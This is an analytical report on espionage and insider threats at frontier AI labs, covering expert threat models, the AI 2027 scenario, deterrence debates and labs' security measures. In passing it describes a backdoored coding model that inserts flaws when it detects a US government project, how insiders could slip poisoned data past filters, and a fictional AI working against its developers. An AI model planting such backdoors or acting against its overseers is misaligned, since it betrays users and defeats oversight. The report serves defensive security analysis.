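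Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation central to their defences. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, and at the third, a lab sets up formal compartments. The fourth level uses encryption to separate the compartments, so that an employee planted by a foreign government could see only one area of research. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most secret compartments or does secret work from home, and staff might live on site.

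This would be hard on researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. Participants with an intelligence background mostly thought measures such as soundproof rooms and electronically shielded buildings were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

*AI Security Priorities*, the other large expert exercise of 2026, ranked possible projects instead of attacks. Gekker and colleagues asked 14 workshop participants which projects would matter most, and seven other experts how difficult each would be. A national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance. Government-supported background checks for lab staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

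One group of experts ranked background checks low, while the other considered human intelligence the worst threat. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups answered different questions. A threat can be serious even if the obvious response to it does little good, and a spy with a clean record would pass many background checks. The ranking also covered all of AI security, including the control of AI agents, so background checks were compared with many other measures.

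### Why one paper rates insiders "moderately likely"

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call insiders "moderately likely" to attack a frontier model. The rating covers sabotage and hidden changes to a model's behaviour, such as training a coding model to insert security flaws when it detects an American government project. It does not cover theft, and they give no percentage or time period.

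Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders risk prosecution and civil lawsuits, which should deter many of them. But an insider who does decide to act already has access and knows where monitoring is weak. An outsider can plant harmful text on public websites and hope that a lab trains on it, but the data for the later stages of training is mostly private. An insider could study the filters for this data and write examples to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne also think labs may check private data less carefully because they trust its source.

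They worry about executives, who can override security controls and explain away unusual access, and about junior engineers, who handle the training data and weights directly.

The legal deterrent may be weaker than Banerjee and Aarne suppose, since Ding received less than a year in prison for stealing thousands of pages. Their categories also overlap. They consider foreign governments the most likely attackers, and an employee recruited by one would belong in both groups. The "moderately likely" rating may therefore understate how much they worry about foreign agents in particular.

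Sabotage is easier than theft in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to take anything out of the building. Limits on outgoing data are among the best defences against the theft of weights, but they would not stop an employee from altering a training set.

### What lab staff told Gladstone AI

The founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US government agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies while studying AI security in coordination with the State Department. The founders, brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, described what they had heard to The Washington Times (2024).

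They said that employees took work laptops to a nearby Starbucks and that some people ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Edouard Harris also recounted a conversation between an AI worker and a lab's security official, who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. Jeremie Harris thought this was a poor argument, since a thief has no reason to show off what it has stolen.

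Gladstone would not say which lab each problem came from, to protect its sources. This is reasonable, because employees who could lose their jobs are unlikely to speak otherwise. But it means readers can't tell whether the problems were widespread or came from one badly run office, or whether a lab has since fixed them. The laptops might have held secret code or nothing important. The story about the security official reached the newspaper at third hand, through an insider and then Harris, and the official had no chance to reply.

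Gladstone's interviews are decent evidence that some lab employees thought security was lax in 2024. They are much weaker evidence for Edouard Harris's claim that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis". Harris did not identify a specific theft, and employees can see careless habits without knowing whether a spy has exploited them. Gladstone also advises the government on these dangers, so it has some interest in officials taking them seriously.

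The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment.

### How much a spy could gain

Edouard Harris said that theft had left the United States with no lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that leaked algorithmic secrets could wipe out a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. Sceptics reply that Chinese developers can learn most of what they need by reading published papers, hiring experienced researchers, querying American models and doing their own research.

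The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms is a starting point for a rough estimate of what a spy could add. According to the RAND study, the computing power used to train leading models has also grown about fivefold a year, so a leading lab's "effective" computing power grows about 15-fold a year.

Suppose one lab is a year ahead of another in both respects, and the second steals every algorithmic secret behind that lead. The theft shrinks the gap from a factor of 15 to a factor of 5. At the usual rate of progress, the second lab would need 12 × ln 5 / ln 15, or about seven months, to make up the rest. Even a complete theft would therefore remove only about five months of the twelve-month lead, because the second lab would still have fewer chips.

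This probably overstates what a typical spy could deliver, since some of the year's progress would already be public and one employee rarely knows all the rest. But the calculation relies on averages, and a single unusually important method could be worth much more. A spy can also report which experiments failed. Labs seldom publish these, and knowing about them could save a competitor with few chips a lot of computing power. The atomic spies seem to have helped Soviet physicists in a similar way, by making them more certain about which designs would work.

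Stolen weights would close the whole gap at once, but only until the leader released a better model. The benefit would last longer if the thief used the stolen model to write code and run experiments for its next model. This is part of why weight theft matters so much in the scenario *AI 2027*, and it becomes a stronger reason to worry about weights as AI does more of the research.

The current gap is already fairly small. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models still seem to be some months behind. The real gap may be larger, because these comparisons leave out stronger models that American labs have not released. By the same calculation, stealing every algorithmic secret behind a seven-month lead would cut it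 to about four months.

Chinese developers have also caught up quickly without any known spy. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and kept its training method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its own method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as an example of a secret that outsiders can spot and reverse-engineer once a product is on sale. However, OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's work may not have been entirely independent.

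People often exaggerate how cheaply DeepSeek did this. The $5.6 million it reported spending covered only computing power for the final training of the model underlying its reasoning model, not earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put its total hardware spending well above $500 million. DeepSeek's success suggests that a well-funded Chinese lab with good researchers can get close to the frontier, but not that anybody can do it for a few million dollars.

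The sceptics seem to be right that a country can stay within a year of the American labs without theft. Spies can still be useful, because a country that is only months behind is well placed to use what they bring. They may also become more valuable as labs publish less. According to The Washington Times, Google DeepMind told members of Congress in 2023 that it was reconsidering what to publish because of how China might use it.

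The small gap is weak evidence of how much theft has already occurred. Today's similar Chinese models don't prove that anyone stole anything, and the security official in Gladstone's story was equally mistaken to take their earlier absence as proof that nobody had.

### Checking experts against outcomes

Someone who estimates how easily a spy could steal from an AI lab may never learn whether they were right, as a weather forecaster soon does, because thefts can stay hidden. RAND's interviewees from national security said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. If so, they have evidence that outsiders lack, but outsiders can't check how well they interpret it.

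Access to secrets does not guarantee good estimates. On 20 September 1949, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably get one in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested its bomb three weeks earlier, and within days of the estimate it was clear that the CIA had underestimated the threat.

Experts in the 2024 study gave similar answers about ordinary hacking, which companies face constantly and can learn from, so these judgements may deserve the most trust. Their answers varied much more on recruitment, break-ins and the abilities of the strongest states. They agreed that insiders in general are a serious risk, but a lab can't work out from this whether to expect one spy in a decade or five this year.

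The three studies are not independent, so their agreement also counts for less than it seems to. Several people worked on more than one of them, as is normal in a small field. Sella Nevo worked on the 2024 study and both of the 2026 expert exercises. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of the security company Irregular, co-wrote the 2024 study and *AI Security Priorities*. Vijay Bolina and Lisa Einstein advised on the 2024 study and co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*.

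Some claims also have less evidence behind them than their wording suggests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents, who are hard to catch. The claim is plausible, and the cases of the atomic spies support it, but the paper cites only one source for it, an article about insider threats. A reader who sees the same warning in several such papers could easily mistake repetition for new evidence.

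Threat models are more useful for finding gaps in a lab's defences than for predicting theft. A security team can go through the 44 routes and ask what would stop each one, without knowing how often spies use it. It can also test some of the defences. One of RAND's experts said that automated tests of classified networks, which are supposed to have no link to the internet, detected about 300 unintended connections a year. A lab could similarly ask trusted employees to try to smuggle out harmless files, and count how many get caught. This would measure how well its defences work, but not how many employees would ever try to steal something.

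## Scenarios and exercises: imagined spies and uninformed allies

A threat model lists separate ways to steal from a lab. A scenario combines them into a story in which thefts have consequences and governments react. The story can reveal problems that a list would miss, such as a testing agreement that doesn't cover the model an ally most needs to know about, but it can't show that any of the events will happen. A detailed story also tends to feel more likely than a vague one, although each added detail could turn out to be wrong.

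### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), whose first author used to work at OpenAI, follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on building models that can do AI research, so each model speeds up work on the next.

In the story, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, sending home algorithmic secrets and sometimes code. In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence plans to steal model weights as well. China's leaders think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. They can steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one, which might be too well protected to steal.

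By January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, and the company decides not to release it. Only 200 employees and 50 American officials are supposed to know everything it can do. China waits until February, then steals Agent-2's weights by using an insider's administrator access to get into the servers. The insider might be helping willingly, under threat, or without realising it. The attackers copy the file in pieces and finish within two hours.

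The main text refers to "legions" of spies at OpenBrain, but a footnote mentions only several among the people who know about Agent-2. The footnote also says spies are often coerced, for example through relatives in China. It is closer than the main text to the estimates in the scenario's security supplement.

An AI agent that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has already disconnected its main data centres from outside networks. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and the company cuts most of its data centres' outside connections.

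By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers, whom it considers potential whistleblowers. One spy, who is not Chinese, remains. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the spy might be a blackmail victim, sympathise with the Chinese Communist Party, or believe the secrets are going to another country. The government catches the spy in August by wiretapping employees, but by then China knows the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

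The purge is one of the more believable parts of the story, because a ban on foreigners at Los Alamos would also have missed three of the four known spies. But the writers chose who the last spy would be, so the story adds no evidence that such purges fail.

### How London is left out

OpenBrain has promised to share its models with AISI before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company. It uses its best models only internally, so it can keep them from AISI without breaking the agreement. The European Union is also behind because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models there.

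American officials learn much more. In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The company does this because the executive branch is practically the only body that could stop it, and Britain has no such power.

In *AI 2027*, the Five Eyes allies get useful information and limited access to Agent-3 only in August, when the United States wants their goodwill in case of a conflict with China. OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September. In October a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against the company, and the allies realise that they have been seeing "glimpses of obsolete models". European leaders publicly accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and demand a pause, and China and Russia join them. The secrecy therefore loses the United States much of the goodwill it wanted. It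 also kept more from Britain, which knew almost nothing, than from China, which had an informant inside the project.

The loophole is realistic. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that American and European rules in 2025 focused on models released to outside users, and that unclear definitions could let models that companies use internally escape oversight. A voluntary testing agreement that depends on a release date would have the same weakness.

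It is less clear why Britain's other sources would fail. British intelligence works closely with American agencies, which know after February that China has Agent-2. Those agencies would have good reasons to warn an ally that a hostile government now has a model almost as good at hacking as the best humans, and the scenario doesn't explain why nobody does.

### The estimates behind the spies

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the reasoning behind the espionage plot. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's writers, estimated how many OpenBrain employees would have authorised access to a substantial share of the company's most useful recent secrets, and how many of those employees would be actively leaking them to China.

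| Date | Employees with access | Employees leaking to China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 |

These figures are estimates, not counts of known spies. Dean started from a rate of 0.5%, roughly the rate of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and raised it to 1% as China's interest in AI grew. The Manhattan Project is a questionable basis for comparison. Its spies were mostly communists who volunteered, and China may find it harder to recruit people with money or threats. The project is also famous partly because spies got in, so a more representative sample of secret projects might give a lower rate.

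Dean also used polls from two workshops on AI security. At an online session in January 2025, about ten participants estimated the chance that 200 top AI researchers on a government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had tried to avoid selecting any. They put it at 51% for an American project and 32% for a Chinese one.

These numbers imply a fairly small risk for each researcher. If every person has the same independent chance *p* of being compromised, the chance of at least one spy among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 200 people, a 51% chance implies that *p* is about 0.36%, or one person in 280. At Dean's peak rate of 1%, the chance would be 87%. At the participants' implied rate, cutting the group to 50 people would lower the chance of a spy to about 16%. This is a good argument for compartmentalisation, which reduces the risk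 even if the lab doesn't know who the spy is.

In the other poll, at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 people (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. The 78% is the share of people who thought a theft more likely than not, rather than their estimate of its probability. People who attend AI security workshops are probably more worried about theft than other experts, and both polls were small.

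One poll result doesn't fit the plot very well. The January participants gave only a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole weights in 2027. Dean raised this estimate because he expected the government to be paying more attention by then. In the story, however, the company notices almost immediately. If Washington hadn't known about the theft, it would have had less reason to attack DeepCent, require clearances or wiretap employees, and China might have stolen the next model too. The writers told readers they had thought a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was a toss-up.

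Dean also roughly estimates how much easier algorithmic secrets are to steal than weights. He thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get some of these secrets in 2025. He says leaking one kilobyte of secrets a month involves about a million times less data than leaking two terabytes of weights. The true ratio is about two billion, which strengthens his point.

### What players do in exercises

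In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or other parties to an imagined crisis and respond to each other's decisions. About 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*. The scenario doesn't describe who played or what they did, so readers can't tell whether players repeatedly chose to steal weights and exclude allies or whether the writers added those events.

More is known about Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. In 2024 its facilitators published their observations from 43 games over four years. Teams playing governments and AI companies choose policies and research investments over several turns, negotiate with each other, and can act against their rivals. Facilitators decide the outcomes.

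The facilitators found that races between teams were destabilising and that cybersecurity was critical to how AI development went. Players often made international agreements, but these were hard to keep. This suggests that people in such positions readily think of both cooperation and ways of undermining it. The games are much weaker evidence about how often spies would succeed, because success in a game depends on rules the designers chose. Players also don't have to deal with an ally for decades after betraying it, as governments might.

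### Why a leak might be a disaster

In Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that America's lead over China would give it time to make advanced AI safe. An American lab with a lead of a year or two could spend six months fixing a dangerous model and still be ahead, but with a lead of only a month or two it could hardly stop without falling behind. A leak that helped China catch up would therefore make an accident more likely, even if the United States narrowly won the race.

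Aschenbrenner worried most that weights would be stolen just as models became able to do AI research. China could then automate its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind. He wanted isolated data centres, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, and intensive vetting and monitoring of staff. He thought this would require government help.

Some people object that so much security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replied that progress at 90% of the usual speed is better than full speed with everything stolen. But a lab that adds security bears the whole slowdown itself, while its American competitors share the benefit of keeping secrets from China, so labs are unlikely to do enough voluntarily.

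He also argued that private companies can keep short, valuable secrets. Some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to destroy the firm's advantage. Such secrecy is therefore possible against commercial rivals, but those firms aren't usually a top priority for a foreign intelligence service.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped persuade Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite in 1940. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor. Without Fermi's results to correct them, they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Some historians think German officials knew that purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because it seemed cheaper, so secrecy may have mattered less than Aschenbrenner suggests.

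### Why a leak might prevent a war

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worried more about a country using a large lead to dominate everyone else. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), the paper argued that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage from superintelligence. A superpower would instead threaten to sabotage the rival's project first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that it could threaten cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and power facilities.

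If both countries know this, neither should try to race ahead, because the attempt would provoke an attack. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works only if each country has a good idea of what the other is doing. Spies can provide that knowledge, and can reassure their own government when the other side is not rushing to build superintelligence.

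Suppose a Chinese spy learns that an American lab is six months from automating AI research, and copies the method. Aschenbrenner would see a disaster, because the method would help China catch up and America would lose the time it needed for safety work. Under MAIM, the warning about the lab's progress could be useful, because it would give China time to threaten sabotage, and American leaders who expected this might slow down or negotiate.

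Leaking a warning about a lab's progress has different effects from leaking its method, but the same employee may know both. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) similarly argues that spying to monitor a rival is hard to separate from stealing secrets to win. Even under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a stolen method could be destabilising if it persuaded China that it could reach superintelligence first.

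The main disagreement is about what a country would do with a large, secret lead. Leaks are dangerous if the country would use the extra time to make its models safe. But secrecy may be more dangerous than leaks if the country would use its lead to dominate its rivals, or if those rivals would attack because they expected this.

*AI 2027* supports Aschenbrenner's side of this argument more than the other. OpenBrain's leaders find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but are reluctant to stop using it because DeepCent, helped by the stolen weights, is only two months behind. Spying does lead China to want an arms control treaty, as one would hope under MAIM. American diplomats aren't interested in the scenario's treaty, but a different writer could have had them agree to it.

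### Can spies see enough to deter?

A government may misread what its spies find. In a hypothetical scenario from AI Frontiers, American intelligence sees China stockpiling advanced chips and assumes it is racing to superintelligence, when it is really building an ordinary cloud computing service. An attack in response could start a needless war. A government could also make the opposite mistake, watching chips and data centres but missing a better algorithm. DeepSeek's reasoning model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the company's work was hardly secret.

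MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a ban on frontier AI development, which countries would enforce by airstrike if necessary. That proposal assumes that governments can detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans, and MAIM assumes much the same. If the last steps to such AI took only days, a spy's report could arrive too late.

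Dean estimates that in December 2027 American cyberattacks will be slowing China's AI progress by 40%, while Chinese attacks will be slowing America's by only 5%, because the leading country also has the better AI hackers. If that is right, China could not deter the United States with cyberattacks alone. It would have to threaten physical attacks, which are much more likely to lead to war.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the paper's critics and defended deterrence as the best available option. The paper had already proposed better communication between rivals and ways to verify each other's work. In principle, China could learn from inspections how far an American project had got without learning its methods, which would be much better than relying on spies. The paper suggests that AI tools could help with this, but they don't exist yet.

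### Revisions, and what happened in 2026

Most criticism of *AI 2027* has been about its timing. In an online discussion, a reader asked why a graph of AI progress curved upwards so steeply, since a more ordinary trend would delay the events by years. One of the writers replied that they had formed their views before the data in the graph came out. In July 2025 the team added a year and a half to its median forecast for when an AI could outperform the best human programmers. In December it corrected a mistake in how it drew one of the curves. The writers also said that 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts, and that their median dates were later.

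A delay wouldn't change the espionage argument much, since China could steal a model in 2029 for the same reasons as in 2027. The extra time would help labs improve their security, but it would also help foreign services recruit.

Some of the scenario's assumptions about 2026 have held up well. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, rates frontier companies' security at about RAND's SL3, the level the scenario assigned to OpenBrain by then. It also suggests that the latest models may rival some of the most sophisticated human hackers. The best Chinese models are still some months behind, close to the scenario's six-month gap. But in the scenario, China starts merging its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026. There is no public sign that this has begun, and those companies still release competing models.

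The evidence on spies is much less conclusive. Neither the Alfozan case at OpenAI nor the Ding case at Google has shown that China has a spy inside a leading lab. The lack of a confirmed theft of weights doesn't count against the scenario yet, because no theft occurs in it until February 2027.

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for human-level AI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody has publicly shown that such a leak happened. But it's hard to say he was wrong, because he didn't specify which breakthroughs he meant and a successful spy would leave little public evidence.

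UK AISI's loss of early access to a model in 2026 fits the scenario's general concern about allies. But the two governments' testers have continued to cooperate. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American ones, according to AISI. This suggests that the two governments still work together on a common rival, but it is weaker evidence that Britain can see unreleased American models.

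The allies in *AI 2027* complain and call for a pause, but they don't try to build their own frontier models. A 2026 paper publicised by the University of Surrey suggests real allies might. It compares AI with satellite navigation, where doubts about access to American GPS led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. The paper warns that unexplained limits on AI could lead allies to make similarly expensive copies. That would leave more labs for foreign spies to target.

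## Company documents and security tests: how labs guard against insiders

Frontier AI labs already have many of the defences that OpenBrain adopts too late in *AI 2027*. The public knows about them mainly from what the labs choose to publish, although several break-ins in 2026 gave some idea of how well the defences work.

One of the most detailed lists of planned security measures dates from October 2024, when Anthropic was preparing for ASL-3, its standard for models that could seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The list is still on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the plans non-binding, so they are better evidence of what its security team wanted than of the measures it uses today.

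### Vetting and compartmentalisation

Before hiring someone, a lab can confirm their identity and qualifications, call former employers and look for a criminal record. These checks stop some applicants who lie about who they are, such as North Korean remote workers with stolen identities. They don't stop a planted candidate who has a real degree and a clean record, and they can't show whether a foreign service will later recruit or threaten an employee. An applicant's years abroad are harder to check, but a lab that rejected people for that reason would lose many of its researchers.

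Intelligence agencies give their employees lie-detector tests, but most American companies can't legally do so. The tests may not be very effective, since Ana Montes passed one while she was spying for Cuba.

Compartmentalisation limits the damage from a spy whom vetting has missed, and it shortens the list of suspects if a secret leaks. Anthropic planned several levels of clearance, with permissions based on role, to cover training techniques as well as model weights. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

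But each person can still leak their own part of the work, and senior researchers usually know several parts. Internal AI models create a newer problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that labs often give these models access to training systems, security controls and private code. An employee who can't open another team's files may be able to ask a model that can. A lab can prevent this by giving the model only the permissions of the person using it, but that makes the model less useful for combining ideas from different teams.

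### Two-person approval

Two-person approval means nobody can access the weights alone. In Anthropic's plan, an employee has to give a reason, confirm their identity with a physical security key and get a colleague's agreement before receiving temporary access with as few permissions as the task allows. Most researchers would instead use tools that let them work with a model without accessing its weights.

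This stops a lone thief or a hacker who has stolen one password. Romeo Dean polled workshop participants for *AI 2027*, and their answers implied that about one top researcher in 280 would be compromised. If that rate applied to everyone with access, and each person's risk were independent, the chance that both people in a random pair were compromised would be 1 in 280², or about 1 in 78,000.

The real protection is much weaker than that, because the second person only needs to be busy or trusting, not a spy. Someone who approves 30 reasonable requests a day probably won't look hard at the next one, and an insider who works on the weights will often have a good reason to ask. The approval system's administrators may also be able to bypass it.

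### Limits on outgoing data

Because model weights are so large, a lab can make them harder to steal by capping how fast data leaves the network that holds them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had started doing this.

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Moving it at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The table compares this with a page of plain text and with 14,000 such pages, about as many as prosecutors say Linwei Ding took from Google.

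| What the insider takes | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page of text | 3 kilobytes | 0.0002 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 14,000 pages of text | 42 megabytes | 3 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Weights of a one-trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |

At the lower speed, the security team has three months to notice the theft, and the lab may have released a better model before the transfer finishes. An insider would need more than a gigabit a second to move the same file in two hours, as the thieves do in *AI 2027*. A file of several terabytes would take proportionally longer, though compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve the time.

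The cap has to apply to the total traffic leaving the network. An insider with ten separate routes, each limited to 1 megabit a second, could copy out the terabyte in about nine days. A bigger difficulty is that a lab has to send answers to its customers. If its models write a million words a second at six bytes a word, the answers alone use 48 megabits a second, and at that rate the terabyte could leave in less than two days. The lab therefore needs some way to tell answers from stolen weights.

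Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes a prototype the company has built to check whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. It is mainly meant to detect tampering with the model, but it should also make it harder to disguise pieces of the weights as answers.

Limits on how much data can leave the network are a good defence for model weights, but they are almost useless for algorithmic secrets, which can fit on one page. A cap low enough to block that page would also stop the lab from sending email. Software can search outgoing messages for secret terms, but an insider can reword the secret, or memorise it and type it out at home.

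Labs often run their models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which leaves another gap because the administrators there are insiders too. One remedy is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so an administrator can run the model but can't read the weights. Experts in Gekker and colleagues' exercise ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security projects.

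### Devices, buildings and behaviour

A memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so limiting network traffic does little good if people can plug storage devices into the lab's computers. Labs can disable the ports, allow only approved software on work laptops and keep phones out of sensitive rooms. They can also use locks, cameras and sweeps for listening devices. Anthropic planned regular sweeps, and OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room during a sweep of its own.

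According to the Financial Times, by mid-2025 OpenAI was requiring fingerprint scans to enter some rooms. Such scans would have defeated a trick Ding used at Google, where a colleague scanned his badge while he was away. They would not stop an employee from photographing a work laptop's screen at home. A lab can prevent this by letting people read the most sensitive material only in a supervised room, but researchers would find that very inconvenient.

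Behaviour monitoring looks for unusual activity, such as an employee opening files from unrelated projects or copying far more than usual. It can catch an insider even when each action is permitted on its own. It is much less useful against someone who reads only what their job requires and leaks a little of it.

False alarms are a serious problem because foreign agents are rare. Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff, four of whom are foreign agents, and its monitoring flags three of the agents and 1% of everyone else. That 1% is about 40 people, so only three of the 43 people flagged, or 7%, are agents. A flag is therefore a good reason to check someone's records, but far too weak to justify accusing them.

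Decoys produce fewer false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights on its network, and an employee who opens them should at least have to explain why.

Anthropic aims to be close to what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, with central records of all its critical AI development and AI models searching those records for worrying behaviour by both people and AI agents. Google's defences recorded Ding's uploads long before anyone connected them with a theft. Anthropic's plan could help with this kind of weakness because AI models can read every log, which people can't.

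However, a central record of everything important that a lab does would also be very valuable to a spy. Letting many employees search it would undo much of the compartmentalisation, while limiting access to a few would make those employees the ones most worth recruiting.

### Exit checks and calling the FBI

When someone resigns, a lab can cut off their access, collect their devices and search their past file transfers. Of these steps, the search is the most likely to reveal a theft. Ding and one of the engineers of Iranian origin who allegedly took Google's chip secrets both signed statements that prosecutors say were false, so such statements are of little use except as evidence in a later trial.

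Exit checks often come too late, and even an early search can't detect what an employee remembers. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI said it discovered the copying only after he had resigned. The suit did not accuse him of working for a foreign government.

A company that suspects espionage can refer the case to the FBI, which can get search warrants, watch a suspect outside work and stop them at an airport. The FBI can also check the suspect against intelligence the company has no access to. The company and the FBI may disagree about timing, because a company usually wants the suspect out of the building before investigators have finished watching them.

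Referral depends on the company recognising that a foreign government might be involved. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its internal messages because executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The executives may have been right, but the FBI was in a better position to find out.

### What five companies promise

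The five main American developers have each published a safety framework. The table shows the commitments in them that bear most directly on insiders.

| Company | Document | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, October 2026 | Keep protections at least as rigorous as ASL-3, which covers only basic insider threats |
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Make safeguards robust to malicious people inside and outside the company |
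| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Aim for RAND's SL2 for models that could help with serious cyberattacks or weapons, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it |
| Meta | *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | Restrict high-risk models to a core research team and critical-risk models to a few experts |
| xAI | *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 | Prevent theft by a motivated attacker who isn't working for a state |

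These promises are hard to compare because Google DeepMind names a level of defence, Meta says who may have access, and xAI says which thieves it expects to stop. But none of them promises to protect all of its best models against an employee who works for a capable intelligence service. Google DeepMind comes closest, since SL4 should stop most operations by such services, but it reserves SL4 for models that could automate AI research. For models that are dangerous only in cyberattacks, it recommends SL2, which is below the lowest RAND level that covers insiders. Google DeepMind also says that how far it follows its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures.

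Anthropic is unusually explicit about which insiders its security standard leaves out. ASL-3 originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore doesn't cover an employee whom a foreign government has recruited, even if the employee is unsophisticated. It also leaves out many of the people best placed to steal model weights. Anthropic explained that month that the basic insiders it still covered were people without even temporary access to the systems that process weights.

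Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The timing raises the suspicion that the company narrowed the standard because it would soon have to meet it. But the narrower version was probably more honest. In a risk report from February 2026, which *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes, Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

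The February report was the first under a rewritten policy, which relies on public goals and regular risk reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest, took effect on 8 July. One security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. Anthropic has not published the full list, so outsiders won't be able to tell which improvements it has missed.

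Another project tested what research would be like on an isolated network, which RAND's SL5 requires. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the first phase slipped from 15 May to 30 September because the company moved people to more urgent security work. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a small prototype to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, had done little on the accompanying physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Researchers at Anthropic therefore don't yet work under anything like SL5.

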